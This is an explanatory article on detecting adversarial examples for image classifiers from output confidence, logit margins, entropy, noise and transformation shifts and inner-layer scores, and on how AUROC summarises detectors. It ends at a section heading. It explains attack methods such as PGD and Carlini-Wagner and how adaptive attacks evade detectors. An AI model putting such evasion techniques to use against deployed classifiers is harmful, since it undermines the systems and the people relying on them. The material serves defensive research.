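# Detecting adversarial examples from the confidence of a defended network, and judging the detectors by AUROC

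## What is an adversarial example, and what does a detector have to do?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the standard case, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that labelled the original correctly gives the altered version the wrong label. A detector is a test, run alongside the network, that tries to flag such inputs so that the system can refuse to act on them. Many detectors use only the network's output, especially its confidence.

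Most of the research uses image classifiers, and much of it uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes such as truck and airplane. The problem also extends beyond images. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) mentions malware classifiers, which fail at their purpose if an attacker can make a malicious file pass as harmless with a few slight edits that leave it malicious.

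A targeted attack must make the network predict a wrong class chosen in advance, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong class. For both kinds, evaluations usually count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

### Logits, confidence and budgets

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

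pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax outputs are probabilities that lie between zero and one and sum to one. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and that probability is the network's confidence. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, softmax gives roughly 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the confidence is roughly 0.94. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

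High confidence does not guarantee a correct answer, especially under attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked an undefended network for classifying handwritten digits. It misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Researchers write the perturbation as δ, so the attacked image is x + δ, and measure the size of δ with a norm. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, which can stay small even when many pixels change a little. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The attacker's perturbation budget, ε, caps the chosen norm. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no norm matches human perception perfectly, but they use these three because earlier work did.

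The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L∞. A digital image usually stores each of its red, green and blue values as a whole number from 0 to 255, which the network receives rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each of the image's 3,072 values independently by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If every value changes by the full 8/255, the perturbation has an L2 length of about 1.74. The usual L2 budget is only 0.5, so results under the two budgets are not interchangeable.

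The easiest way to see why such small changes are enough is to consider a linear model, as Goodfellow and colleagues did. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, with weights averaging 0.1 in absolute value. The attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each pixel with a negative one by the same amount. Every change raises the score slightly, and together they raise it by about 9.6. Having more pixels makes the total larger without changing the L∞ norm of the perturbation.

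### Attacks inside a fixed ball

One family of attacks takes the budget as given and does as much damage as possible within it. Its standard member is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, still count among the de facto methods for testing vision models. The attacker tries to solve

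maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where θ stands for the network's weights, y is the true class, and L is a loss function. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, which grows as the probability of the true class falls. The permitted images form a "ball" around x (under L∞ it is really a cube).

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update in this form:

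xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL tells the attacker, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the size, α is the step length, and Π projects the result back into the ball. For L∞ the projection is simple clipping, one value at a time:

Π(z) = min( max(z, x − ε), x + ε )

The attacker also keeps every value between 0 and 1, so the result is still a valid image. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2, four upward steps bring the earlier red value of 120 to 128. A fifth would bring it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, is the special case of a single step of length ε.

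PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the ball, because the loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and so resistance to PGD became the working standard for resistance in general.

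The point at which PGD stops matters for detection. Cross-entropy can keep rising after the label has changed, and it is highest when the network gives a wrong class the greatest possible confidence, so PGD keeps increasing it after the attack has succeeded. Doldo and colleagues note that the standard implementations in three software libraries run every step without checking for success. On an undefended ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 4/255 and steps a quarter that size, they found that the median image needed only three steps to change class. Evaluations often run 20, 100 or even 1,000 steps.

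### Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation

The other family fixes the outcome, a changed label, and minimises the size of the change:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to class(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

Gradient methods cannot handle the condition on the class directly, since it is highly non-linear. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a penalty. In their L2 attack, for a target class t, the attacker solves

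minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where Z(x′) are the logits. The difference inside f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target. It is positive while another class leads and negative once the target class has won. The constant c sets the exchange rate between a small perturbation and a changed label. If c is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than it needs to be. The attacker finds a good value by binary search, rerunning the whole optimisation each time.

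Carlini and Wagner used logits in f because softmax is almost flat around a clean image that the network classifies confidently. They measured the average gradient of a cross-entropy objective as about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial one, so no single value of c suits both.

The parameter κ controls how confidently the network misclassifies the adversarial image. The outer maximum keeps f from falling below −κ, so raising the target's logit more than κ above the largest other logit does not reduce f further. At κ = 0 the image barely crosses the boundary between two classes, and the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that any further small change may undo the attack. Even rounding the pixels back to whole numbers weakens the attack somewhat, so Carlini and Wagner repaired the image where necessary by adjusting one pixel value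 at a time.

If the target class's logit leads the runner-up's by κ, the target class is e^κ times as probable. When these two classes hold nearly all the probability, κ = 0 gives a confidence close to 0.5 and κ = 5 gives about 0.993. By choosing κ, the attacker can almost directly set the confidence that a confidence-based detector relies on.

Two other minimum-norm attacks recur in the literature on detectors. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the classifier as linear near the current image, moves the image to the closest class boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It enlarges the final perturbation by 2% so that the image crosses the boundary. The fast minimum-norm attack, from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021), takes PGD-like steps inside a ball whose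 radius shrinks when the current image fools the network and grows when it does not, which keeps the search close to the boundary. Pintor and colleagues also note that with any minimum-norm attack, once the tester knows the smallest successful perturbation for each image, they can compute the network's accuracy at every budget without another run.

The name "Carlini-Wagner" can mislead, because many evaluations use only the attack's loss function and search for the most damaging perturbation inside a fixed ball. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss this way, in one variant with κ = 50. More recently, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a 30-step Carlini-Wagner attack under L∞ with the same 8/255 cap as its PGD attacks. Such an attack has no term that rewards a smaller perturbation, so a detector's result against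 it is a poor guide to its result against the minimum-norm version.

### Defended networks

Adversarial training is the most widely studied way of making a network resist these attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues had already mixed fast-gradient examples into training in 2014. Mądry and colleagues then stated the goal as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

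The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD on every image against the current network, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The strength of the attack matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the single-step method at large budgets, the network overfitted to that method's narrow set of perturbations and showed no resistance to PGD.

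Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. Nobody can test every perturbation within the budget, so every published robust accuracy is an upper bound that a stronger attack could lower.

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images. Results have improved a great deal since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 98 networks that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists for this perturbation budget, all tested with a standard ensemble of four attacks. The most robust network has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, and the averages across all 98 are 87.49% and 53.44%.

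A "defended network" here means one trained or modified to resist adversarial examples, usually by adversarial training. It is not necessarily safe. Of every 100 test images, the best network in Bunzel's comparison misclassifies about 6 without an attack and classifies about 75 correctly even under attack. It classifies the other 18 or so correctly only when they are not attacked. For the average network in the comparison, there are 34 such images. These images are the reason for adding a detector to a network that already has a defence.

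### What a detector adds

A detector decides whether the system should use the classifier's answer. It does not change that answer, and it does not have to work out what the image really shows. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues, 2024) presents detecting the attack and invalidating the prediction as the alternative to keeping a model accurate under attack.

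Nearly all detectors compute a score s(x) for each input, higher when the input looks attacked, and compare it with a threshold τ. If s(x) > τ, the system rejects the input by withholding the label or passing the case to a person. Otherwise, it returns the label. The simplest score is one minus the network's confidence.

With a lower threshold τ, the detector catches more attacked inputs (a higher true-positive rate) but also rejects more clean ones (a higher false-positive rate). Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, leave the choice of threshold to the defender because it depends on how much harm a wrongful rejection does. They report results at a false-positive rate of 5%, a common setting in earlier work, and at 50%, which they call an extreme upper bound because it would reject half of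 all legitimate inputs. Even 5% is a serious problem in some uses, because a system that handles 10,000 clean images a day would reject 500 of them. Many papers report no single threshold and instead give the AUROC, one number that summarizes performance across all thresholds.

A detector also changes what counts as a successful attack. An attack on the classifier alone succeeds if the image gets a wrong label, but with a detector in place, the same image must also get a score no higher than τ. The attacker will try to meet this second condition only if they know about it.

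Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker has full access to the classifier but does not know that a detector is in place, and so runs a fixed attack, either PGD or a minimum-norm attack as described above. A perfect-knowledge attacker also knows the detector and its parameters, and designs an adaptive attack to get past both the classifier and the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector the defender uses and how it was trained, but cannot inspect the trained detector. This attacker can train a substitute, find images that get past it, and try them on the real system.

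Carlini and Wagner regard the fixed attack as the weakest of these tests, one that any detector should pass trivially. A detector that fails it will fail the others too. Passing it is much weaker evidence, because a fixed attack doesn't use the detector's score to choose the perturbation. A high detection rate may therefore reflect a quirk of that particular attack, such as PGD's tendency to drive confidence up, which a better-informed attacker could avoid.

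The adaptive attacker faces a harder optimisation problem. PGD is simple because its only constraint is the ball, which clipping enforces exactly. Bryniarski and colleagues observe that with a detector, the attacker needs both a wrong label and a low detector score. Both requirements are non-linear, and the attacker can make only one of them the objective, which leaves the other as a constraint that clipping can't enforce. A badly balanced attack may use the whole budget to lower the detector's score while the network still gives the correct label. An adaptive attack may therefore fail because the detector is strong, or only because the attacker balanced the two requirements badly.

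## Which statistics of a network's output can reveal an attacked input?

The detector scores that need the least computation use only the logits that the network already computes to classify an image. Such a score can work only if attacked images produce unusual logits, and attacks can make logits unusual in opposite ways. An attack that stops just past a class boundary leaves two classes almost tied, while an attack that keeps raising the loss puts one wrong class far ahead of the rest. More elaborate detectors use all the logits, several runs of the network, or the outputs of its inner layers.

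### Confidence, margin and entropy

Researchers often call a network's confidence, maxᵢ pᵢ(x), the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. They use it to detect attacks because networks tend to be less confident when they make ordinary errors. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) compared confidence with six other scores for detecting a network's mistakes on clean images from CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and none of the six had a higher AUROC.

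The logit margin is the gap between the largest logit, z₍₁₎, and the second largest, z₍₂₎:

γ(x) = z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎

The margin is zero on the boundary between two classes, so a very small margin may mean that an attacker has pushed the image just across it. Margin and confidence usually increase together, but confidence also depends on the remaining classes. In a ten-class network, a margin of 3 gives a confidence of about 0.95 if the other eight classes have negligible probability, and about 0.69 if they all tie with the runner-up.

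Entropy measures how widely the network spreads its probability:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and log K when K classes are equally likely (about 2.30 for ten classes). Entropy can distinguish images that have the same confidence. With ten classes and a top probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 if one other class has the remaining 0.5 and 1.79 if the other nine classes share it equally.

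The table below gives all three statistics for a clean image and two attacked versions of it. The true class is the first of three, and both attacks make the network predict the second.

| Image | Logits | Confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (5, 2, 1) | 0.94 | 3.0 | 0.27 |
| Attacked, just over the boundary | (3.0, 3.1, 1) | 0.49 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| Attacked, far over the boundary | (0, 9, 1) | 0.9995 | 8.0 | 0.004 |

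A detector that rejects every image with a confidence below 0.8 catches the image just over the boundary but passes the one far over it. Rejecting margins below 1 or entropies above 0.5 leads to the same decisions. On all three statistics, any threshold strict enough to reject the image far over the boundary would also reject the clean image, which has a lower confidence, a smaller margin and a higher entropy. The defender could instead reject images with very high confidence, but many clean images also have a confidence close to 1.

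Real networks behave the same way. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (Aigrain and Detyniecki, 2019) measured how well confidence separates clean from attacked CIFAR-10 images on an undefended network. The AUROC was 0.95 against DeepFool, which stops near the decision boundary, but 0.144 against the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD. Chance is 0.5, so the network was usually more confident about BIM's attacked images than about clean ones.

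### Measures that split uncertainty into kinds

The entropy of a prediction can be high for two reasons. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data would not resolve, as when a handwritten digit is halfway between a 1 and a 7. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which arises when an image is unlike anything in the training data, so that networks which fit those data equally well disagree about it.

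Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argued that a detector needs to measure epistemic uncertainty, on the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie away from natural images, in regions where the training data do not constrain the network. A detector that uses entropy would also reject genuine images that are ambiguous, whereas one that uses epistemic uncertainty should accept them.

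A network with fixed weights gives only one answer per image and cannot disagree with itself. Smith and Gal therefore used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same image through the network T times and switches off a random selection of units on each run. If pₜ is the softmax output of run t and p̄ is the average over all runs, then

total uncertainty = H(p̄)

aleatoric part = (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

epistemic part = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

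The epistemic part is the mutual information between the label and the network's weights, which is how much one would learn about the weights from the correct label. If two runs both give probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), the total uncertainty is 0.69, all of it aleatoric, and the mutual information is zero. If one run gives (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), the average is still (0.5, 0.5) and the total is still 0.69. But each run is nearly certain, so the aleatoric part is only 0.06 and the mutual information is 0.64. Some detectors instead use the variance of the probabilities across runs. Smith and Gal showed that this variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information, which may explain why it works for detection.

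Mutual information cannot exceed the total entropy, so an attack that makes every run confident in the same wrong class drives both to zero.

Smith and Gal tested the measures on photographs of cats and dogs, using 20 runs per image and fixed attacks. They counted both ordinary clean images and clean images with added random noise as unattacked. Mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.73 against BIM at the smaller of two budgets, while the entropy of the averaged output scored 0.07. Mutual information scored 0.56 against the single-step fast gradient sign method, and 0.50 when they counted only the attacks that changed the label. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, they found meaningless images that the dropout network classified with confidence. They suspected that dropout covers only a small neighbourhood of the possible weights. A small ensemble of separately trained dropout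 networks removed some of these failures.

The division into two kinds is also less settled than the formulas suggest. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, point out that the average entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty, and that it depends heavily on which networks the average includes. They propose a different starting point, which compares the prediction p of the network in use with the prediction p* of the unknown true model:

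total uncertainty = H(p) + KL(p ‖ p*)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single network, the aleatoric part is the entropy of its output. The epistemic part requires an estimate of p*, which must come from other networks or other settings of the weights, so a single run gives only the first term.

### Classifiers trained on all the class scores

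A single threshold on the margin can flag unusually small margins or unusually large ones, but not both. A second classifier that receives all of the network's class scores can learn a more complicated rule.

Uelwer, Michels and De Candido (2021), in *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores*, used a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points, here with a curved boundary. They attacked every image in the network's training set, ran the clean and attacked versions through the network, and trained the support vector machine to tell the two groups of score vectors apart, without changing the network. They compared it with an earlier method by Kwon and colleagues that applies a threshold to the difference between the two largest scores.

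On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a standard network, the extra scores made little difference against any single attack. The support vector machine correctly sorted 89.5% of images into clean and attacked when the attack was BIM, compared with 85.5% for the two-score method. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the figures were 93.6% and 93.5%. The gap was much wider when the two attacks were mixed, at 88.3% compared with 70.5%. A wider gap is expected if the mixture contains some attacked images with very small margins and others with very large ones.

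The highest result against BIM, 98.7% on the VGG19 network, is less impressive than it looks because the perturbations on that network were large. Uelwer and colleagues tuned the perturbation size separately for each network until BIM succeeded about 95% of the time. The average perturbation had an L2 length of 8.99 on VGG19, compared with 0.23 on ResNet18.

Aigrain and Detyniecki trained a small three-layer network on the logits to predict whether the main network's answer was correct. They chose logits because softmax keeps only the differences between them and discards their absolute size. On handwritten digits, the largest logit averaged 16.5 for clean images that the network classified correctly, 10.8 for BIM images and 3.4 for DeepFool images. Aigrain and Detyniecki suggest that an attack can raise the probability of the wrong class more easily by lowering the other logits than by raising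 that class's own. A confident adversarial example may therefore have a smaller largest logit than a clean image classified with the same confidence.

On CIFAR-10, the small network raised the AUROC against BIM from 0.144 to 0.979. Against DeepFool, its AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for plain confidence.

Both detectors need attacked images for training, which Aigrain and Detyniecki list among the main drawbacks of their method. In both studies, the test images were made with the same attack methods as the training images, and neither study tested its detector against an attacker who knew about it.

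### How the logits shift under random noise

Another approach is to disturb the input slightly and see how the output changes. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed that an adversarial perturbation is fitted closely to one image, so random noise partly undoes it. The noise is usually too weak to restore the correct label, but it should move the logits toward the true class. The logits of a clean image should not move in any preferred direction when noise is added.

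Let y be the class that the network predicts and z any other class. The detector first computes the difference between their logits, f, and then the change in that difference after adding noise η:

f_{y,z}(x) = Z(x)_z − Z(x)_y

g_{y,z}(x, η) = f_{y,z}(x + η) − f_{y,z}(x)

A positive g means that class z has gained on the predicted class. Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so a raw shift of 2 might be normal for cat and dog but unusual for cat and truck. Roth and colleagues therefore measured the mean μ and standard deviation σ of g for each pair on clean training images, and standardised each shift:

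ḡ_{y,z}(x) = average over η of [ g_{y,z}(x, η) − μ_{y,z} ] / σ_{y,z}

The detector flags the image if ḡ exceeds a threshold τ_{y,z} for at least one class z.

The image far over the boundary in the table above has logits of (0, 9, 1). Suppose that adding noise changes them, on average, to (1.5, 7.5, 1.2). The network still predicts the second class with a confidence above 0.99, so a confidence threshold would still accept the image. But the first class's logit is now 6 below the second's instead of 9, a shift of 3, and the third class's is 6.3 below instead of 8, a shift of 1.7. If both shifts are typically 0.5 for clean images of the second class, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised shifts are 5 and 2.4. With a threshold of 3 for both, only the first class's shift is large enough for the detector to flag the image, so the detector also identifies the first class as the likely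 original.

The detector requires no change to the network, only the means, the standard deviations and one threshold for each pair of classes. Roth and colleagues describe the test as independent of the attack, although they say they calibrated it on L∞ perturbations. An optional additional classifier, which recovers the original label, does require attacked images for training.

The test worked very well against fixed attacks. On the largest of three CIFAR-10 networks, it flagged 99.1% of images attacked with 20-step PGD at 8/255 and 0.2% of clean ones. On five ImageNet classifiers, it flagged at least 99.6% of images attacked with PGD at 2/255 and at most 1.9% of clean ones. Varying the number of PGD steps from 10 to 1,000 made almost no difference. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, it flagged 91.6% of images attacked with the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and 4.8% of clean ones.

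Roth and colleagues found that their adversarial examples were on average farther from the nearest boundary than the clean images, with a mean L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. Closeness to a boundary therefore does not explain these rates, and the noise test detects something other than a small margin.

When an attacker who knew about the noise optimised the perturbation over 100 noisy copies of the image, detection on the largest CIFAR-10 network fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% of clean images flagged. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) later presented an attack designed to evade the test, and it succeeded. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the test wrongly assumed that all adversarial examples share the peculiarities of those made by standard attacks.

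### Whether the prediction survives a change to the image

A horizontal flip or a slight zoom leaves the content of most photographs unchanged, so a network's prediction should not change much either. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, built a detector on this idea. It runs the network once on the image x and once on a transformed copy t(x), and uses the KL divergence between the two softmax outputs as its score:

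s(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x) · log[ pᵢ(x) / pᵢ(t(x)) ]

The score can be high even if the predicted label stays the same. Suppose that flipping the clean image from the table changes its logits from (5, 2, 1) to (4.8, 2.1, 1). The score is about 0.002. Now suppose that flipping the image that lies far over the boundary changes its logits from (0, 9, 1) to (4, 6, 1). The network still predicts the second class, but the score is about 0.13, more than 50 times higher.

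The defender only has to choose a transformation and a threshold. Bahat and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how well the detector worked on CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without flipped images. Many networks are trained on flipped images, and this could have removed the signal. Bahat and colleagues suggest that it didn't because a network can learn to classify an image and its flipped copy correctly without learning to give them the same output.

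Against a fixed, untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0, the horizontal flip reached an AUROC of 0.936 and 0.976 on two CIFAR-10 networks and 0.966 on ImageNet. A 5% zoom did almost as well, and changing the brightness curve did slightly worse. The advantage over plain confidence grew as κ increased and the attack became more confident. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of confidence fell to around 0.5 or lower, while that of the transformation score stayed high. Bahat and colleagues also ran PGD but omitted the detailed results, saying their detector handled it easily.

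They also tested an attacker who knew the detector. When the detector used the ordinary softmax and a horizontal flip, all targeted attacks on ImageNet images got past a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images. Dividing the logits by 0.12 before the softmax, which makes the score depend mainly on the top few classes, reduced the attacker's success rate to 53%. It also raised the average distortion to about ten times that of the fixed attack, enough to be visible.

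Not every attack produces fragile images. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) describes a related test that measures the entropy of the network's output as a mask slides across the image. Four of the nine attacks, including BIM and PGD, produced images whose entropies under the mask closely resembled those of clean images. The choice of disturbance evidently matters, since Roth and colleagues reliably detected PGD images using random noise. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, combined six mild changes to the image and separated PGD images from clean ones better than confidence did.

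### Confidence scores from many layers

An attack only has to control the classifier's final output. Capelli and colleagues therefore designed MACS (Multi-layer Analysis for Confidence Scoring), a score that measures whether the activity in a network's earlier layers fits its final answer. If an attack makes the network label a cat as a truck with high confidence, the activity in the last layer may look typical of trucks while the activity in earlier layers does not.

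The defender first prepares a reference pattern for each class, using clean training images:

1. For each chosen layer, a matrix factorisation of the layer's weights gives a way to compress its many input values into a short vector.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the compressed vectors from the training images into groups.
3. The defender counts how often each class occurs in each group. If 80% of the training images in one group are cats, membership of that group counts as 80% evidence for "cat".
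4. Each image now has one set of class probabilities per layer. Side by side, these form a table G with a row for each class and a column for each layer.
5. For each class, the defender adds up the tables of the training images that the network classified correctly and confidently, then rescales every column to sum to one. The result is the class's reference table, P.

For a new image, the detector computes G and compares it with the reference table of the predicted class, using cosine similarity:

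s = Σ P · G / ( ‖P‖ ‖G‖ )

The detector multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds the products. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a low score suggests an attack, so the detector rejects images that score below a threshold. This method requires no retraining of the main network and no attacked images.

Capelli and colleagues tested MACS on CIFAR-100 with two networks, the convolutional VGG16 and the transformer ViT-B/16, using only fixed attacks. They compared it with plain confidence and feature squeezing, an older method that compares the network's output on an image with its output on filtered copies. The AUROCs were as follows.

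| Score | VGG16, PGD | VGG16, Carlini-Wagner | VGG16, DeepFool | ViT-B/16, PGD | ViT-B/16, Carlini-Wagner | ViT-B/16, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| MACS | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Using the inner layers helped most against PGD, where detection from confidence was little better than chance. On VGG16, using them made results slightly worse against the two minimum-norm attacks.

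Even with the improved AUROCs, the detectors miss many attacks at a practical threshold. When Capelli and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of the clean images that the network classified correctly, MACS accepted 73% of the PGD images on VGG16 and 53% on ViT-B/16, compared with 85% and 71% for confidence. Feature squeezing did better, at 32% and 48%, but it took roughly 290 and 180 times as long as the network's prediction, mostly because of one slow filter. MACS added about 2.8 times the prediction time on VGG16 and slightly less than the prediction time on ViT-B/16.

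## What does AUROC measure, and what does it leave out?

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacked inputs a detector flags against the share of clean inputs it flags, at every possible threshold. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) traces the statistic to the analysis of radar systems in the 1940s.

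AUROC is the chance that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one. It does not measure how the detector will perform at the one threshold a defender uses. Its value also depends on which inputs the tester counts as attacked and which as clean.

### From thresholds to a curve

Suppose a detector gives four clean images scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and four attacked images scores of 0.04, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60. Lowering the threshold τ step by step gives the following rates.

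| Threshold τ | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.07 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.045 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.03 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. It starts at (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everything. Flagging one more attacked image moves the curve up by a quarter, and flagging one more clean image moves it right by a quarter.

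Every move to the right adds a vertical strip to the area under the curve. The strip is a quarter wide, and its height is the share of attacked images that score higher than the clean image just flagged. That share is 0.5 for the clean image with a score of 0.40, 0.75 for those with 0.10 and 0.05, and 1 for the one with 0.02. The area is therefore

¼ × (0.5 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1) = 0.75

Counting pairs gives the same answer. The attacked image with a score of 0.04 outranks one clean image, the one with 0.30 outranks three, and the other two outrank all four. The attacked image therefore ranks higher in 12 of the 16 possible pairs, or 0.75.

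With continuous scores, the sum over strips becomes an integral. If f_c and f_a are the probability densities of the clean and attacked scores, then

AUROC = ∫ TPR(t) · f_c(t) dt = ∫ [ ∫ₜ^∞ f_a(s) ds ] f_c(t) dt = Pr(s_attacked > s_clean)

The factor f_c(t) dt is the width of a strip, and the inner integral is its height. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives the full proof.

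Hanley and McNeil (1982) stressed in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that the result requires no assumption about the shape of either distribution. They also showed that the area equals the Wilcoxon statistic, which is the average score over all pairs when a correctly ranked pair scores 1, a tie ½ and a wrongly ranked pair 0. In their example, one reader rated 58 normal and 51 abnormal brain scans on a five-point scale. Of the 2,958 pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan, the reader ranked 2,487 correctly and tied 310, so the area was 0.893. Detector scores can also tie, for example when the computer rounds the confidence for many images to exactly 1.

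An AUROC is an estimate, and small test sets make it imprecise. The 2,958 comparisons are not independent, because each scan appears in more than 50 of them. Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error takes this into account:

SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (n_a − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_c − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n_a n_c)

Here A is the AUROC, and n_a and n_c are the numbers of attacked and clean inputs. Q₁ is the chance that two random attacked inputs both outrank one random clean input, and Q₂ is the chance that one random attacked input outranks two random clean inputs. The standard error for the scans was 0.032. If the scores follow exponential distributions, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.023 with 100 clean and 100 attacked images, and about 0.007 with 1,000 of each.

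### Chance level and values below it

An AUROC of 1 means that every attacked input scores higher than every clean one, so some threshold separates them. If the score has nothing to do with attacks, each threshold flags equal shares of attacked and clean inputs. The curve then follows the diagonal, and the AUROC is 0.5.

An AUROC below 0.5 means attacked inputs usually score lower than clean ones. Reversing the score changes an AUROC of A to 1 − A. If Aigrain and Detyniecki had flagged high confidence instead of low on CIFAR-10, their AUROC would have risen from 0.144 to 0.856 against BIM but fallen from 0.95 to 0.05 against DeepFool. The defender has to choose a direction before knowing which attack is coming, so a tester should not reverse the score separately for each attack.

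A score can be useful even when its AUROC is 0.5. Suppose half of the attacked images score lower than every clean image and the other half score higher. Each clean image then scores lower than exactly half of the attacked ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. A detector with two thresholds, one at each end of the clean range, would still separate the images perfectly.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. One minus the confidence and the negative logarithm of the confidence rank images identically, so they have the same AUROC. Scores can also change a great deal while their AUROC barely changes. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) used an image's distance from the nearest class boundary to predict whether a network had classified it correctly. Adversarial training with a very small budget increased the median distance from 0.0009 to 0.0033 for correct predictions and from 0.0002 to 0.0005 for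 wrong ones, but the AUROC only went from 0.829 to 0.825. A defender who kept the old threshold after this training would have accepted many more wrong predictions.

### Two detectors with the same area

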